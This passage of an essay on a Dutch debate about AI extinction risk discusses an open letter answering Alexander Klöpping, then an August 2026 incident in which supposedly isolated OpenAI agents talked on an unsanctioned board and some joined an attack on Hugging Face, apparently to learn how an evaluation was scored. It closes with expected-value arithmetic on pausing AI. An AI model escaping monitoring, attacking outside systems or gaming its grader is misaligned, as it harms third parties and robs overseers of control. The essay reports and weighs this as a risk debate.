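The Dutch dispute centred on a television appearance by the technology commentator Alexander Klöpping. On the talk show *Eva* on 10 September 2026, he said that some scientists had put a number on the chance that AI will exterminate humanity. Eleven specialists, including the professors Felienne Hermans, Antal van den Bosch and Iris van Rooij, replied eight days later in an open letter, Vrij Nederland's *AI-specialisten* (2026). They assumed he meant an Anthropic employee's estimate of about 10 per cent, and wrote that there is no substantiation for it, however hard one looks.

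They are right that nobody has derived the 10 per cent figure from data, and Klöpping should have named his source. But that doesn't mean the true risk is 0.01 per cent, a figure that isn't based on a calculation either. When experts who have thought about a danger give widely different estimates, it is sensible to treat the risk as very uncertain.

The letter also objects to describing AI in human terms. Klöpping had said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "panicked" at the thought of being discovered. The signatories reply that panic needs a heart, lungs and a belly. Marc van Oostendorp discussed this argument in *Kunnen bots in paniek raken?* (2026). He was less interested in the complaint about Klöpping's airtime, because talk shows long ago stopped choosing guests for their expertise. The signatories may well be right that AI can't panic, but that has little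 to do with the danger, just as Deep Blue didn't need to feel ambition to beat Kasparov.

Their technical argument is more relevant. An AI agent always depends on ordinary software and network connections, which people can monitor and cut off. The signatories therefore ask whether OpenAI's agents had "escaped" that summer or whether the company simply lacked good monitoring. METR, an independent evaluator, had investigated the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI eventually stopped them, which supports the letter's argument that people can cut agents off. But poor monitoring is one way people could lose control of AI, so it is not much of an alternative explanation.

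The incident also weakens Crary's April argument. She doubted that language models would become agents because, she argued, agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether one should act on it. Whether or not OpenAI's agents could do that, they broke into another company's systems. METR thought they did this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which fits Christiano's worry about AI cheating the grader. The Vrij Nederland letter rightly insists that one attack is still far from a takeover.

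### What longtermism adds

Even if we give no moral weight to future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million of the people alive today. Saving that many people through malaria prevention would cost about £350 billion. Whether any safety programme could do it for less depends on AI and politics, not on moral philosophy.

MacAskill finds a "remarkable overlap" between what is good for people now and what is good for their descendants, and he includes the control of AI in it. But the two can conflict over how long to delay advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, and that a one-year pause in its development would cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Among people alive today, the pause would save 40 million lives in expectation but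 allow 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented, so anyone who counts only them should oppose it. A longtermist who accepts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would expect the pause to save 50 trillion lives and should support it. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the pause would allow only six million preventable deaths, and both should support it.
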